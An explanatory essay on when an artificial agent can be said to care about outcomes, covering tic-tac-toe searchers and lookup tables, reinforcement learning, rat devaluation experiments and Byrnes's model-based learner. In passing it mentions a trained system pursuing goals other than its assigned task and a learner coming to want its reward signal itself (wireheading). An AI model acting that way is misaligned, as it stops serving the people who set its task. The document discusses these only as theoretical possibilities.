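# What it is for an artificial agent to care about outcomes

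## What is meant by saying that an artificial agent cares

An artificial agent is a computer program, or a machine controlled by one, that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. People say that a chess program "wants" to win, or that an assistant built on a language model "cares" whether a task gets done. This is often shorthand, but when people mean it literally, there should be conditions under which it is true. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have looked for these conditions, mostly in work on agency and goal-directedness. An *outcome* is a state of the world, or a course of events, that an agent's actions can make more or less likely. An agent *cares* about an outcome, in the functional sense, if its expectations about whether the outcome will occur guide what it does.

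### Two players with the same moves

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One, the searcher, chooses each move with the minimax algorithm. It runs through every legal continuation to the end of the game and scores each final board +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest score among the positions that can come next if it is the searcher's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. It makes the move that leads to the best score. The other program, the table reader, finds the current board in a list of a few thousand boards and makes the move written beside it. If a programmer filled the list by copying the searcher's moves, the two programs would play identical games against any opponent.

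In AI research, a *policy* is the rule, explicit or learned, that maps an agent's situation to its action. The two programs have the same policy but implement it differently. Unlike the table reader, which has only a policy, the searcher contains a *world model*, an internal structure that predicts what will happen, including the effects of the agent's own actions. Here the model consists of the rules of the game and the assumption that the opponent always finds the best reply. The searcher also does *planning*, which means it predicts the consequences of several courses of action, compares them, and chooses on that basis. It even does a limited kind of *self-prediction*, because to score a move it must work out what it would play on its next turn.

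To test whether either program cares about winning, Shah suggests changing the rules so that three in a row loses. The searcher takes the rules as an input, so it reverses how it scores the final boards and plays the new game perfectly. The table reader still completes a line when it has two marks in it and the third square is free, so it loses. Shah argues that when people say an agent has a goal, they mean to predict what it will do in new circumstances. By that standard, the searcher looks as if it is trying to win and the table reader does not. One could still insist that the table reader is trying to follow its table. Shah thinks such a contrived goal perhaps should not count, but admits that he has no theory of which goals do.

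The test is slightly less clear-cut than it looks, because someone has to give the searcher the new rules. If the old win condition were written into its code, the searcher would keep planning for three in a row and would lose too. The programmer could still repair it by editing one line, whereas the table would need new entries throughout.

### Three answers

On the functional answer, whether a program cares about winning depends on how it selects its moves. The searcher uses predictions of how the game will end, so a different score for a win would produce different moves. Nothing in the table reader represents the end of the game. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), an article in *Mind & Language*, generalizes this view. It argues that the essential property of an agent, natural or artificial, is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, that is, models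 of what would happen if it did one thing or another. Search alone is not enough for a program to have a goal. Shah imagines a program that searches its available actions for one whose name begins with the letter A, and it would be odd to say that this program has a goal. He also doubts that search for the best-scoring action is necessary, since many people pursue goals without, in his view, having a goal stored in the brain to consult when they choose. A functional account therefore has to specify which predictions matter and what they connect to. The fullest version connects a planner's predictions about itself to reward.

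For interpretationists, whether a system has a goal depends on the relation between its behaviour and the people who try to predict it. Daniel Dennett, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that applies Dennett's view to AI safety, recommends dropping the debate over whether a system "is" an agent and asking how much sense it makes, on the information available, to consider it as one. As long as the rules of tic-tac-toe stay the same, observers can predict both programs equally well by assuming that they want to win, and an observer who sees only the moves has equal grounds for ascribing that goal to each. After the rule change, the assumption still works for the searcher but fails for the table reader. An interpretationist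 can accept both results, but then whether the table reader wants to win depends on the range of situations the observer has in mind.

On the historical answer, a system cares about the outcomes that learning or selection has shaped it to bring about. Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that nothing has a goal without a history of a particular kind of learning or selection. The learning has to be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning what an output contributes to success over a whole episode of interaction. AlexNet, an image classifier, fails this condition because the labels it learns to give pictures have no influence on which picture comes next, so there is no instrumental value for it to exploit. A hand-written tic-tac-toe program that searches ahead using rules its programmer supplied also fails, because it has learned nothing and Butlin holds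 that the capacity to plan is not enough for agency. So does a program that plays from a table of moves copied from another system, because he denies agency to mimics that only learn to reproduce another system's behaviour. A program that filled its table by playing thousands of games and keeping the moves that led to wins would pass, and on Butlin's view it would still be an agent after it stopped learning.

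A reader of Shah's essay similarly suggested that the goal-directed behaviour might lie in how the table was made. Shah agreed that some goal or specification picks out the table's moves from all possible ones, but added that it need not be inside the program. Butlin holds that agency requires learning, and he accepts that a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would therefore not immediately be an agent, even though it behaved exactly like one. Dennett had already asked why learning should count for more than evolution or design. Butlin replies that without a learning requirement, thermostats and flowering plants would qualify as agents, but he calls this reply unsatisfying and grants that there is more to say.

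### Learning from reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a training process gives the agent a number, the *reward*, to mark how good an event was, such as 1 for a won game and 0 for everything else. Nobody tells the agent which move was correct, whereas in *supervised learning* every example comes with the right output, as it did for the copied table. Learning from reward is difficult because the reward arrives only when the game ends, perhaps three moves after the one that secured the win.

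A *value function* gets round the delay. It is a learned estimate of the total future reward that an agent can expect from a given state, and for tic-tac-toe it can be a list with one number per board, the estimated chance of winning from there. Boards with a completed line for the learner start at 1, lost and drawn boards at 0, and all others at 0.5, as a guess. The program usually moves to the board with the highest number, with an occasional random move to see what happens. After each ordinary move it corrects the number of the earlier board:

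V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the board after the learner's previous move, s′ is the board after its latest move, and α is a small step size. If α is 0.1 and a board valued at 0.5 leads straight to a win, its value rises to 0.55. If another board valued at 0.5 leads to that one in a later game, its value rises to 0.505. Over many games, credit for a win spreads back to the earlier moves that led to it, and the program learns to set traps several moves deep without searching ahead.

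The term in square brackets is a simple case of a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted, which the learner uses to correct its prediction. When rewards can arrive at any step, the error is usually written as R + γV(s′) − V(s), where R is the reward just received and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. V(s) is the old estimate of the earlier state's value, and R + γV(s′) is the updated estimate.

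This kind of learning is *model-free*, meaning that the program improves from reward without a world model to plan with. (It does need to know which board each of its own moves produces, but it has no model of the opponent.) A *model-based* learner is designed to also learn a world model from experience and plan with it. Butlin describes one, an algorithm called R-Max, that keeps two tables. One records which state to expect after each action. The other records the reward to expect in each state, which makes it a *reward model*, an agent's learned prediction of the reward that a given event will bring. To act, R-Max calculates the consequences of every sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the first step of the most rewarding one. A reward model predicts only the reward from the event itself, while a value function also takes later rewards into account. An opening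 move in tic-tac-toe brings no reward, so a good reward model predicts 0 for it, but the board it leads to can have a high value.

Adam Shimi's 2020 post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* explored the idea that model-based learners have goals and model-free learners have only habits. Shimi borrowed a distinction from psychology between actions controlled by their consequences and habits triggered by a stimulus. The searcher fits the first category well, but Shimi notes that a hand-copied table fits the second badly, because a habit still adapts to its surroundings, if slowly. In the discussion of the post, Shah favored a smooth spectrum over a sharp line. He thought that even a program that escapes mazes by following the right-hand wall, without any model, seems somewhat goal-directed.

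### Feelings, assigned tasks and thermostats

None of this vocabulary implies that a program feels anything. Reward in the update rule above is a number, though textbook writers sometimes compare it with pleasure and pain, and the rule works the same whatever one believes about experience in machines. Butlin also leaves emotion out of his account of minimal agency. Whether an artificial system could have experiences is a separate question, and answering it would not change which of the two tic-tac-toe programs plans.

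Caring also differs from having a task. Suppose the programmer gets a sign wrong, so that the searcher picks the move with the lowest score on each of its turns. Its task is still to win, since the programmer built it for that and its users expect it, but it will now lose whenever the opponent lets it. A system that learns can come to pursue something other than its task even without a coding error, because training preserves whatever earned reward, and several different goals may have earned it equally well in the situations that came up.

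A thermostat reliably holds a room at a steady temperature. Tugby, in *Teleology*, a book on goals and functions in nature, counts it as arguably a goal-directed system, but adds that scientists who use such language do not imply that every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes how one could explain the thermostat by motives, saying that it closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees and wanted it to be at 65. But a simpler explanation covers the same behavior, since a strip made of two metals bends and closes a circuit every time the room cools. The commentary argues that an animal in search of food is different, because it seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases, so saying that the animal wants food unifies facts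 that physiology does not.

A thermostat's metal strip responds to the present temperature. It doesn't predict the temperature that would follow from closing the switch, or compare that temperature with an alternative. A system can even reach the same outcome every time without influencing it. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns.

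### What remains to settle

The three accounts of what caring consists in differ even on programs that play tic-tac-toe. A hand-written search program meets the functional condition but fails Butlin's historical one, while a table that a program learned by trial and error meets the historical condition but fails the functional one. We have a better chance of finding out whether mechanism, behaviour or training history determines whether an agent cares if we study cases where all three are on record.

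What evidence would show that a system cares about something is a separate question. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. In its example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and heads towards the cheese 80% of the time. The mouse's score is how much better one predicts its moves by assuming that it pursues cheese, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that it moves at random. The average log-probability of its moves is −0.50 on the first assumption and −0.69 on the second, so it scores 0.19. A mouse that always heads towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Because the score depends only on the policy and its effects, the searcher and the table reader must score the same for as long as the rules hold.

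MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a change of circumstances can alter the score, and that knowledge of the algorithm inside a network might identify goals more robustly, if researchers had good enough tools to extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such measure can be objective. The mouse's path through the grid is consistent with wanting this piece of cheese, wanting any cheese, or wanting to end its hunger, and the observer has to write one of these goals into the formal model before measuring anything. This objection is strongest when the observer can only watch, because an experimenter who can move the cheese or feed the mouse beforehand can distinguish between at least some of these goals.

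Tests that interfere with a system are therefore getting more attention. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, includes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari that runs from 0, for purely reactive behaviour with no representation of a goal, to 3, for a system that maintains its goals despite distractors or moderate disturbances. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store information about one. Such a test is easy to run on the tic-tac-toe programs. Deleting the win condition ruins the searcher's play, and the table reader has no win condition to delete. The test is harder to run on a network with billions of parameters, because an experimenter must first find whatever serves as the win condition.

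Planning does not seem to guarantee a good goal, since the tic-tac-toe searcher with the wrong sign plans as thoroughly as the correct one. But that program has no other minds to understand and no future beyond nine squares. Some people suspect that an agent able to plan over a long future, with an accurate model of itself and of others, could not keep a worthless or cruel aim. This conflicts with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal.

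## Rats that stop working for food they no longer want

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it expects food and wants it, which psychologists call a *goal-directed action*. It may also press out of *habit*, because past rewards have strengthened a tendency to press whenever the lever is in sight. The two look the same to an observer, so experimenters tell them apart with a test called *outcome devaluation*. They make the food worthless to the rat and check whether it stops pressing the lever.

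### Spoiling the food

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) traces the test with spoiled food to a 1981 paper by Adams and Dickinson, *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Some of them then received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, after eating pellets, and over several rounds they came to eat fewer. A comparison group also had the pellets and the illness, but at separate times. When both groups could press the lever again, this time without receiving pellets, the rats that had been made ill after eating pellets pressed less than the comparison group.

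The test works only if pressing produces no pellets. If pellets still came, a rat acting only from habit would press, taste something nauseating and press less from then on, because the taste would punish pressing directly. *Stimulus control of habits* reports this pattern in rats that had learned to avoid sucrose pellets. They pressed as much as untreated rats when no pellets came, and less only when pressing produced pellets. Without pellets, a rat can cut back only by combining two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

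Dickinson later recalled that rats still pressed the lever to some extent after the food had been paired with illness, and that he and Adams had suspected this was habit. In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the food was paired with illness, but rats that had made 500 pressed as much as rats whose food had not been paired with illness. Long training became the standard way to produce a habit, though it has proved unreliable. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to produce habits in people this way.

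The amount of practice may matter less than whether the learner notices the connection between action and reward. Dickinson argued in 1985 that a rat pressing at a high, constant rate rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so it loses track of the connection between pressing and food. A 2011 experiment by Klossek and colleagues, which used film clips as rewards, fits this idea. All participants performed two actions equally often in training. Those who had been free to choose between the actions later avoided the one whose clip they had tired of, while those who had trained on one action at a time chose both equally.

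### Giving the food away

If a rat presses because pressing brings food, it should also press less when pressing stops making a difference, however much it likes the food. Experimenters test this by handing out the same food whether or not the rat presses, a procedure called *contingency degradation*. They measure the effect of the action as the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

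Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 10% of the seconds in which it presses and in no other seconds, so that ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.10. If the experimenter also delivers a pellet in 10% of the seconds in which the rat doesn't press, ΔP falls to 0. Food still follows presses as often as before, so a tendency to press that grew stronger with every pellet after a press would persist. But animals press less if they have learned the effect of pressing, as *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes.

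Devaluation changes the food's value but not the connection between pressing and food, while free food does the reverse. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* treats an animal's response to changes in what its action does as evidence of belief, and its response to changes in the outcome's value as evidence of desire. In that study, rats given the drug MK-801 still responded to the food's value but seemed less sensitive to the effect of their actions. They may not have been acting on knowledge of what pressing does, because a cue or place that signals food also becomes less attractive when the food loses its value. So devaluation alone can give a false positive. The free-food test has a different weakness. The rat keeps getting food during the procedure, so a model-free learner that keeps separate values for pressing and waiting could slowly learn that both bring food equally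 well.

Responding to both changes doesn't settle how to measure control. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, accepts the comparison with belief and desire but objects that psychologists usually calculate ΔP for reward, which mixes up what an action does with what its result is currently worth. Suppose one person has an action that always brings food and another that always brings water, while a second person has two actions that each bring food or water at random. If both people are equally hungry and thirsty, all four actions are worth the same. But after a large meal, only the person with the reliable actions can choose water. Liljeholm's alternative, *instrumental divergence*, measures how much the outcomes of the available actions differ, whatever they are worth. It is 1 bit for the reliable pair and 0 for the random pair.

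### A sudden taste for salt

Devaluation makes a desirable food undesirable. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, did the reverse with 12 rats, starting with a taste they disliked. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats nibbled the sugar lever and backed away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

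After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that imitate the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever came out, but no salt followed. The rats approached the lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Days later, once their salt levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

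A value function like the one in the tic-tac-toe learner, with one stored number per situation, cannot explain this. Every experience with the salt lever had been bad, so its number would have been negative and stayed negative until the rat tasted salt in its new state. The rats must have remembered which taste the lever predicted and valued that taste afresh. If later rewards are ignored, Robinson and Berridge's formula for the change adds log κ to the learned value, where κ stands for the current state of the brain. In the normal state κ is 1, so log κ adds nothing. If the learned value were −2, a rise in κ to 100 would lift it to about +2.6. But the sugar lever became no more attractive, so κ has to be specific to salt, and the formula does not explain how the brain matches the need to the right taste.

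The salt experiment is also weaker evidence of goal-directed action than it first appears. Pushing the lever had never produced salt, and the metal wasn't salty. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) class the rats' approach to the lever as *Pavlovian*, meaning that a cue triggers it regardless of what it achieves. They think the rats would probably have kept approaching the sugar lever even if doing so had lost them sugar. The rats' predictions guided their behaviour, and the rats valued what they predicted according to their current needs, but nothing suggests that they approached the lever to get salt.

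### When rats have to taste it again

Actions that do earn food can take longer to adjust to the body's needs. The essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* contrasts the salt result with an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Dickinson and Balleine then tested them thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain.

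Making rats ill after they eat a food can have the same delayed effect. In several earlier experiments that Balleine and colleagues review, rats that fell ill once after earning sucrose kept pressing for it until they had tasted it again. Rescorla, however, found that rats cut back without tasting it again. To explain the conflict, Balleine and colleagues looked at how close the action comes to the food. They taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. In a single session with sucrose as the reward, the rats averaged between 5.5 and 6.9 responses of each kind per minute. Eight rats were injected with lithium, which causes illness, straight after the session. The other eight were injected six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose.

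In the next day's test, which provided no sucrose, the rats injected straight away performed the final action less than the others did, but they performed the opening action just as much. In a second experiment, every rat was injected straight away, and half then tasted sucrose again before the test. Those rats performed the opening action less than the rest did, but they performed the final action just as much.

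*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* offers a hypothesis that also covers the salt rats. Inborn circuits respond to bodily needs, but only through vivid expectations of something about to happen, which fade within seconds. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt followed at once. A rat that presses for sugar water still has to walk over and drink it, so at the lever it relies on what it has learned about the drink's value. If this is right, a rat can fail the devaluation test without acting out of habit, because its world model correctly predicts sugar water but its reward model still contains the old value.

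### A definition for machines

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a similar test for any system, natural or artificial. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

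Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

- choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

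So the mouse should choose right. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two chances swap and the mouse should choose left. The same happens if the cheese is as likely to be on the right as before, but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse reaches its chosen side only 25% of the time. A mouse counts as an agent if it switches in both cases once it has had the chance to learn of the change. A mouse that always goes right doesn't count, even though it does equally well in the original setting.

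Further changes show what the mouse wants. Suppose its chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. If it then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, it has no reason to adapt to the location of the cheese, much as a rat has no reason to press a lever for pellets that come anyway. Experimenters can make such changes easily in software, and they now make them with language models in grid worlds.

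Applying the definition takes considerable judgment. Kenton and colleagues' procedure detects an aim only if the model includes a variable for it, or for an intermediate step toward it, and only if the agent can respond to the changes. Their proof that the procedure identifies agents correctly also assumes that every agent makes the best possible choice after every change. The thirsty rats did not do this until they had drunk sugar water while thirsty. An experimenter could count the drink as the rat's way of finding out about the change, but would then have to decide what each system needs to experience before the test is fair.

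Matt MacDermott, who worked on *Discovering Agents*, later co-wrote a critique of it. The procedure depends on separating ordinary variables, such as where the mouse ends up, from "mechanism" variables that set how the ordinary ones behave, such as how slippery the ice is. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. Researchers can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent in one version and none in the other. The critics also consider the procedure a theoretical tool rather than a practical one.

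The definition also doesn't require planning. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could learn of a change through repeated trials, which is the kind of relearning that Adams and Dickinson ruled out by withholding the pellets. Given enough trials, a model-free learner would adapt too. Whether something counts as an agent can therefore depend on what we include in the system. A thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Likewise, the reinforcement learning process that produces a policy counts as an agent, but the policy generally doesn't once it has stopped learning. The tic-tac-toe searcher, given the new rules, adapts before its next move. A program that learned its table from experience might need thousands of new games to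 adapt, but it is also an agent if its training counts as part of the system.

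## A learner that plans by predicting its own rewards

The tic-tac-toe searcher can plan because a programmer supplied both the rules and the score of every final board. A rat has to learn what a lever does and what a food is worth, and the devaluation experiments suggest that it can learn these separately and combine them when choosing what to do. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a program that does the same and argues that its desires are identifiable parts of the algorithm. This is the most complete version of the functional answer, because it specifies which predictions matter and how they lead to action.

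### The parts and how they fit together

Byrnes's program builds a world model from its experience of acting and observing. The model covers both the program and its surroundings, so it can predict the results of each action the program might take. The program also uses its experience of reward to learn a reward model and a value function for the states in its world model. It takes the actions that these parts together predict will bring the most reward. Byrnes requires the source code to contain each part separately, so that an engineer could find where each one is stored in memory, even if nobody could interpret the contents.

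Byrnes's learner also cannot look up the reward for an imagined event. It finds out what the reward is only by receiving it, just as someone might expect a film to be dull the second time and then enjoy it more than before. A chess program can score imagined positions because its code contains a scoring rule that works on any position the search produces.

To score a plan, the learner imagines carrying it out for n steps and adds up the rewards it predicts:

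score = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

The reward model supplies each r̂, starting with r̂₀ for the learner's next step. The world model supplies sₙ, the predicted state at the end of the plan, and V(sₙ) accounts for all the rewards after that. As before, γ is the discount factor. If the world model predicts several possible results, the learner averages their scores, weighting each by its probability. It takes the first step of the best plan, observes what happens, and plans again.

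Experience then corrects the predictions. The world model changes when the next state differs from the predicted one, whether or not any reward arrives. The reward model changes when the reward is a surprise:

r̂ ← r̂ + α(R − r̂)

Here R is the reward received and α is the step size. The value function changes in proportion to the reward prediction error, as the tic-tac-toe table did.

A learner that predicts both reward and value can check its plans for consistency, which would be hard with a value function alone. Suppose that V falls from 10 to 3 between two imagined steps, with no discounting. If the reward model predicts a reward of 7 for that step, the estimates are consistent, because the 7 collected and the 3 still to come add up to the original 10. If the reward model predicts 0, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

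### MuZero

Byrnes takes this last point from MuZero, a program built by DeepMind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero set a new standard on Atari video games and played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. MuZero had to learn the model it used to search ahead, whereas its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched using the rules of the game.

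MuZero turns what it observes, such as an image of the board or the screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. It computes the next hidden state from this one and a possible action, then the one after that, without observing the real game again. At every imagined step it predicts the reward, the value and the policy, meaning the moves it is likely to choose. The policy prediction is a form of self-prediction, because training adjusts it to match the moves that MuZero's own search favours. The search also uses this prediction to decide which continuations to examine.

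MuZero's hidden state only has to support accurate predictions of reward, value and policy. It doesn't have to resemble a chessboard, so MuZero can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". This makes it harder to say what the predictions are about. In chess, a win and the reward for winning always occur together, so MuZero never has to distinguish them. Its games therefore give us no reason to prefer saying that it plans to win over saying that it plans to get the reward for winning.

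Byrnes's interest in such programs comes largely from his view that the human brain works in a similar way. His example is his own wish for a second slice of a Swedish cake. The first bite was better than his brain had predicted, so his brain credited the idea of himself eating that cake. From then on, any thought that made eating it more likely became more attractive, so a daydream could give way to a far-fetched plan for getting some cake, and then to a practical one. This is a hypothesis, but reinforcement learning is a common framework for studying the brain. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, analyse movement control as choosing actions to maximise expected reward, using a predictive world model.

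### A parcel and a charging dock

Imagine a delivery robot with time for one more job before the end of the day. It can go to its charging dock, two steps away, for which its reward model predicts a reward of 10. Or it can deliver a parcel to an address four steps away, for which it predicts 15. The discount factor is 0.9 and the robot expects no other rewards, so the plans score:

- dock: 0.9² × 10 = 8.10
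- delivery: 0.9⁴ × 15 = 9.84

The robot delivers the parcel. If it has learned that a door on the way is locked half the time, and it expects no reward when it can't get through, the delivery's score falls to 0.5 × 9.84 = 4.92 and the robot goes to the dock instead. Its reward model still predicts 15 for a delivery, and only its belief about the world has changed.

Suppose instead that the door is always open, but the robot's last delivery brought no reward. The prediction error was 0 − 15 = −15. With a step size of 0.5, the predicted reward for a delivery drops to 7.5, and the plan again scores 4.92. The robot makes the same choice by the same margin, but this time the change is in something more like a desire. (With a step size of 0.1, one disappointment would leave the score at 8.86, and the robot would prefer the dock only after a second one, when the score reached 7.97.)

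An observer who sees the robot go to the dock cannot tell which of these changes took place, but a second route would help. Suppose a longer corridor avoids the door and reaches the address in five steps. If only the robot's prediction about the door has changed, the long route scores 0.9⁵ × 15 = 8.86, more than the dock scores, so the robot still delivers. If it now predicts less reward from deliveries, the long route scores 4.43 and the robot goes to the dock. Experimenters separate belief from desire in rats in much the same way.

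The robot's predictions about itself can also reverse the choice. Suppose the door is open and the predicted reward is 15, but the robot has often abandoned long trips halfway. Its model now gives a 0.4 chance that it will abandon this one and earn nothing. The delivery scores 0.6 × 9.84 = 5.90, so the robot goes to the dock, even though it has learned nothing new about the door, the address or the worth of a delivery. A planner that assumed it would always finish its trips would have chosen the delivery and overestimated its score by two thirds.

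The robot can also go wrong when its reward model and stored values are inconsistent. Suppose it can look only as far ahead as the dock and relies on stored values for anything more distant. After the unrewarded delivery, its reward model predicts 7.5, but the value it stored for the corridor still reflects the old 15. The delivery plan therefore still scores 9.84, and the robot sets out. Two steps later, the address comes within range and the score drops to 0.9² × 7.5 = 6.08. If the dock is now four steps behind, going back scores 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56, so the robot turns back without delivering the parcel.

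Byrnes expects some incoherence of this sort in any such learner. The learning rule corrects predictions piecemeal, so the same course of action can look good or bad depending on how the learner thinks about it. The learner can remove some of this incoherence without any new reward. If the robot imagines taking the trip, it can find the mismatch and lower the corridor's stored value to agree with the reward model.

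None of this yet explains why the rats suddenly approached the salt lever when their bodies had changed, without any new experience of salt. Byrnes suggests that animals have an extra layer. Learned assessments predict concrete results of a plan, such as how much food or salt it will bring, and a simpler, mostly inborn function weighs those results according to the state of the body. Such a robot would predict how much charge it would gain at the dock, and a fixed rule would convert charge into reward at a higher rate when the battery was low. If the rate doubled, the dock's score would rise from 8.10 to 16.20, and the robot would go there even if it had never docked on a low battery. A learner without the extra layer could acquire the same preference, but only by trial and error.

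### Which part is the caring

To show where the desires are, Byrnes splits the learner into two characters. DEDRA, short for "desire-driven agent", does the planning and starts with no desires. A "little demon" understands nothing about the world, but it sees the reward signal and edits DEDRA's desires whenever they don't match it. If DEDRA rated an event at 10 and the reward turned out to be −5, the demon might lower the rating of whatever DEDRA was thinking about at the time. In the algorithm, DEDRA's desires are the reward model and the value function, and the demon is the rule that corrects them.

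The whole system, including the demon, maximises reward. DEDRA, who makes the choices, has desires about whatever her world model contains. Byrnes concludes that a learner of this kind is generally trying to do something, but generally not trying to maximise its reward signal. A commenter on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* described the goal of such learners as high reward, the kind of description Byrnes wants to correct.

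His conclusion may sound odd, since the robot scores every plan by its predicted reward. But the predictions attach to events in the world model. Suppose a fault in the robot's wiring would make its reward circuit emit 100 if the robot bumped into a certain wall. If the robot has never hit that wall, its reward model may well predict nothing for doing so, and the robot will drive past and deliver the parcel. (A learner that understood its own reward circuit might come to want the signal itself, a possibility known as wireheading.)

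Removing each part shows what it contributes. Without a reward model and a value function, the robot could predict where every route leads but would have no basis for preferring one. It could still model what would happen if it acted differently, which *Agency as a functional kind* treats as essential to agency, but it would not care about deliveries. Without a world model, the robot might still predict a reward of 15 for a delivery, but it could not work out which movements lead to one. If an engineer disconnects the reward signal and stops all further learning, however, the robot makes the same choice tonight. So the robot's caring about the delivery when it chooses consists in the predicted reward and the planning that uses this prediction to select actions.

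Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, also identifies evaluation as what a pure thinking machine lacks. The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". Haas thinks this is basically right about classical computers, and she describes caring as assessing how things are going relative to a goal. In her example, drinking coffee may be rewarding, while grinding the beans has value only because it leads to the coffee. The difference between reward and value thus lets the functional account separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means.

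On the rival view, the agent's aims are in its reward function. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, imagines an agent whose reward function assigns 10 to cheese and 0 to grapes. The agent may choose grapes through ignorance or error, but if its predictions are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it can only choose actions that lead to cheese. Ordinary learning will not change this, because it adjusts the agent's values to fit the reward function without changing the function. Sripada infers that such an agent is not morally responsible for what it does.

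If the robot's owners secretly stop rewarding deliveries, it will still carry the parcel that evening, but the two views explain this differently. On Sripada's view, the robot is mistaken about which action serves its aims, whereas on Byrnes's view, it wants to deliver the parcel and will stop wanting to after enough unrewarded deliveries. The reward function is the better guide to how the robot will behave after long experience, but it cannot explain that evening's trip, which depends entirely on the robot's predictions.

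### Received and predicted reward

Philosophers of mind have had a similar dispute about people. Timothy Schroeder, in a 2004 book and later with Nomy Arpaly, argued that to desire something is to treat it as a reward, where a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning signal. Desires usually lead to action, but a tendency to act is not enough for a desire. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds, gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He doesn't seem to want the radios on. He is rather like the table reader, which completes lines without any interest in winning.

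A reviewer of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* objected that the book conflates two senses of "reward": the ordinary sense, in which people get rewards for things they deserve or have consciously worked for, and the technical sense, in which a reward is something that reinforces behaviour. Discoveries about rewards in the technical sense may therefore explain little about what people ordinarily mean by getting what they want. The objection has less force against a functional account of machines, in which we can define reward as a number in a training process without claiming anything about the everyday word.

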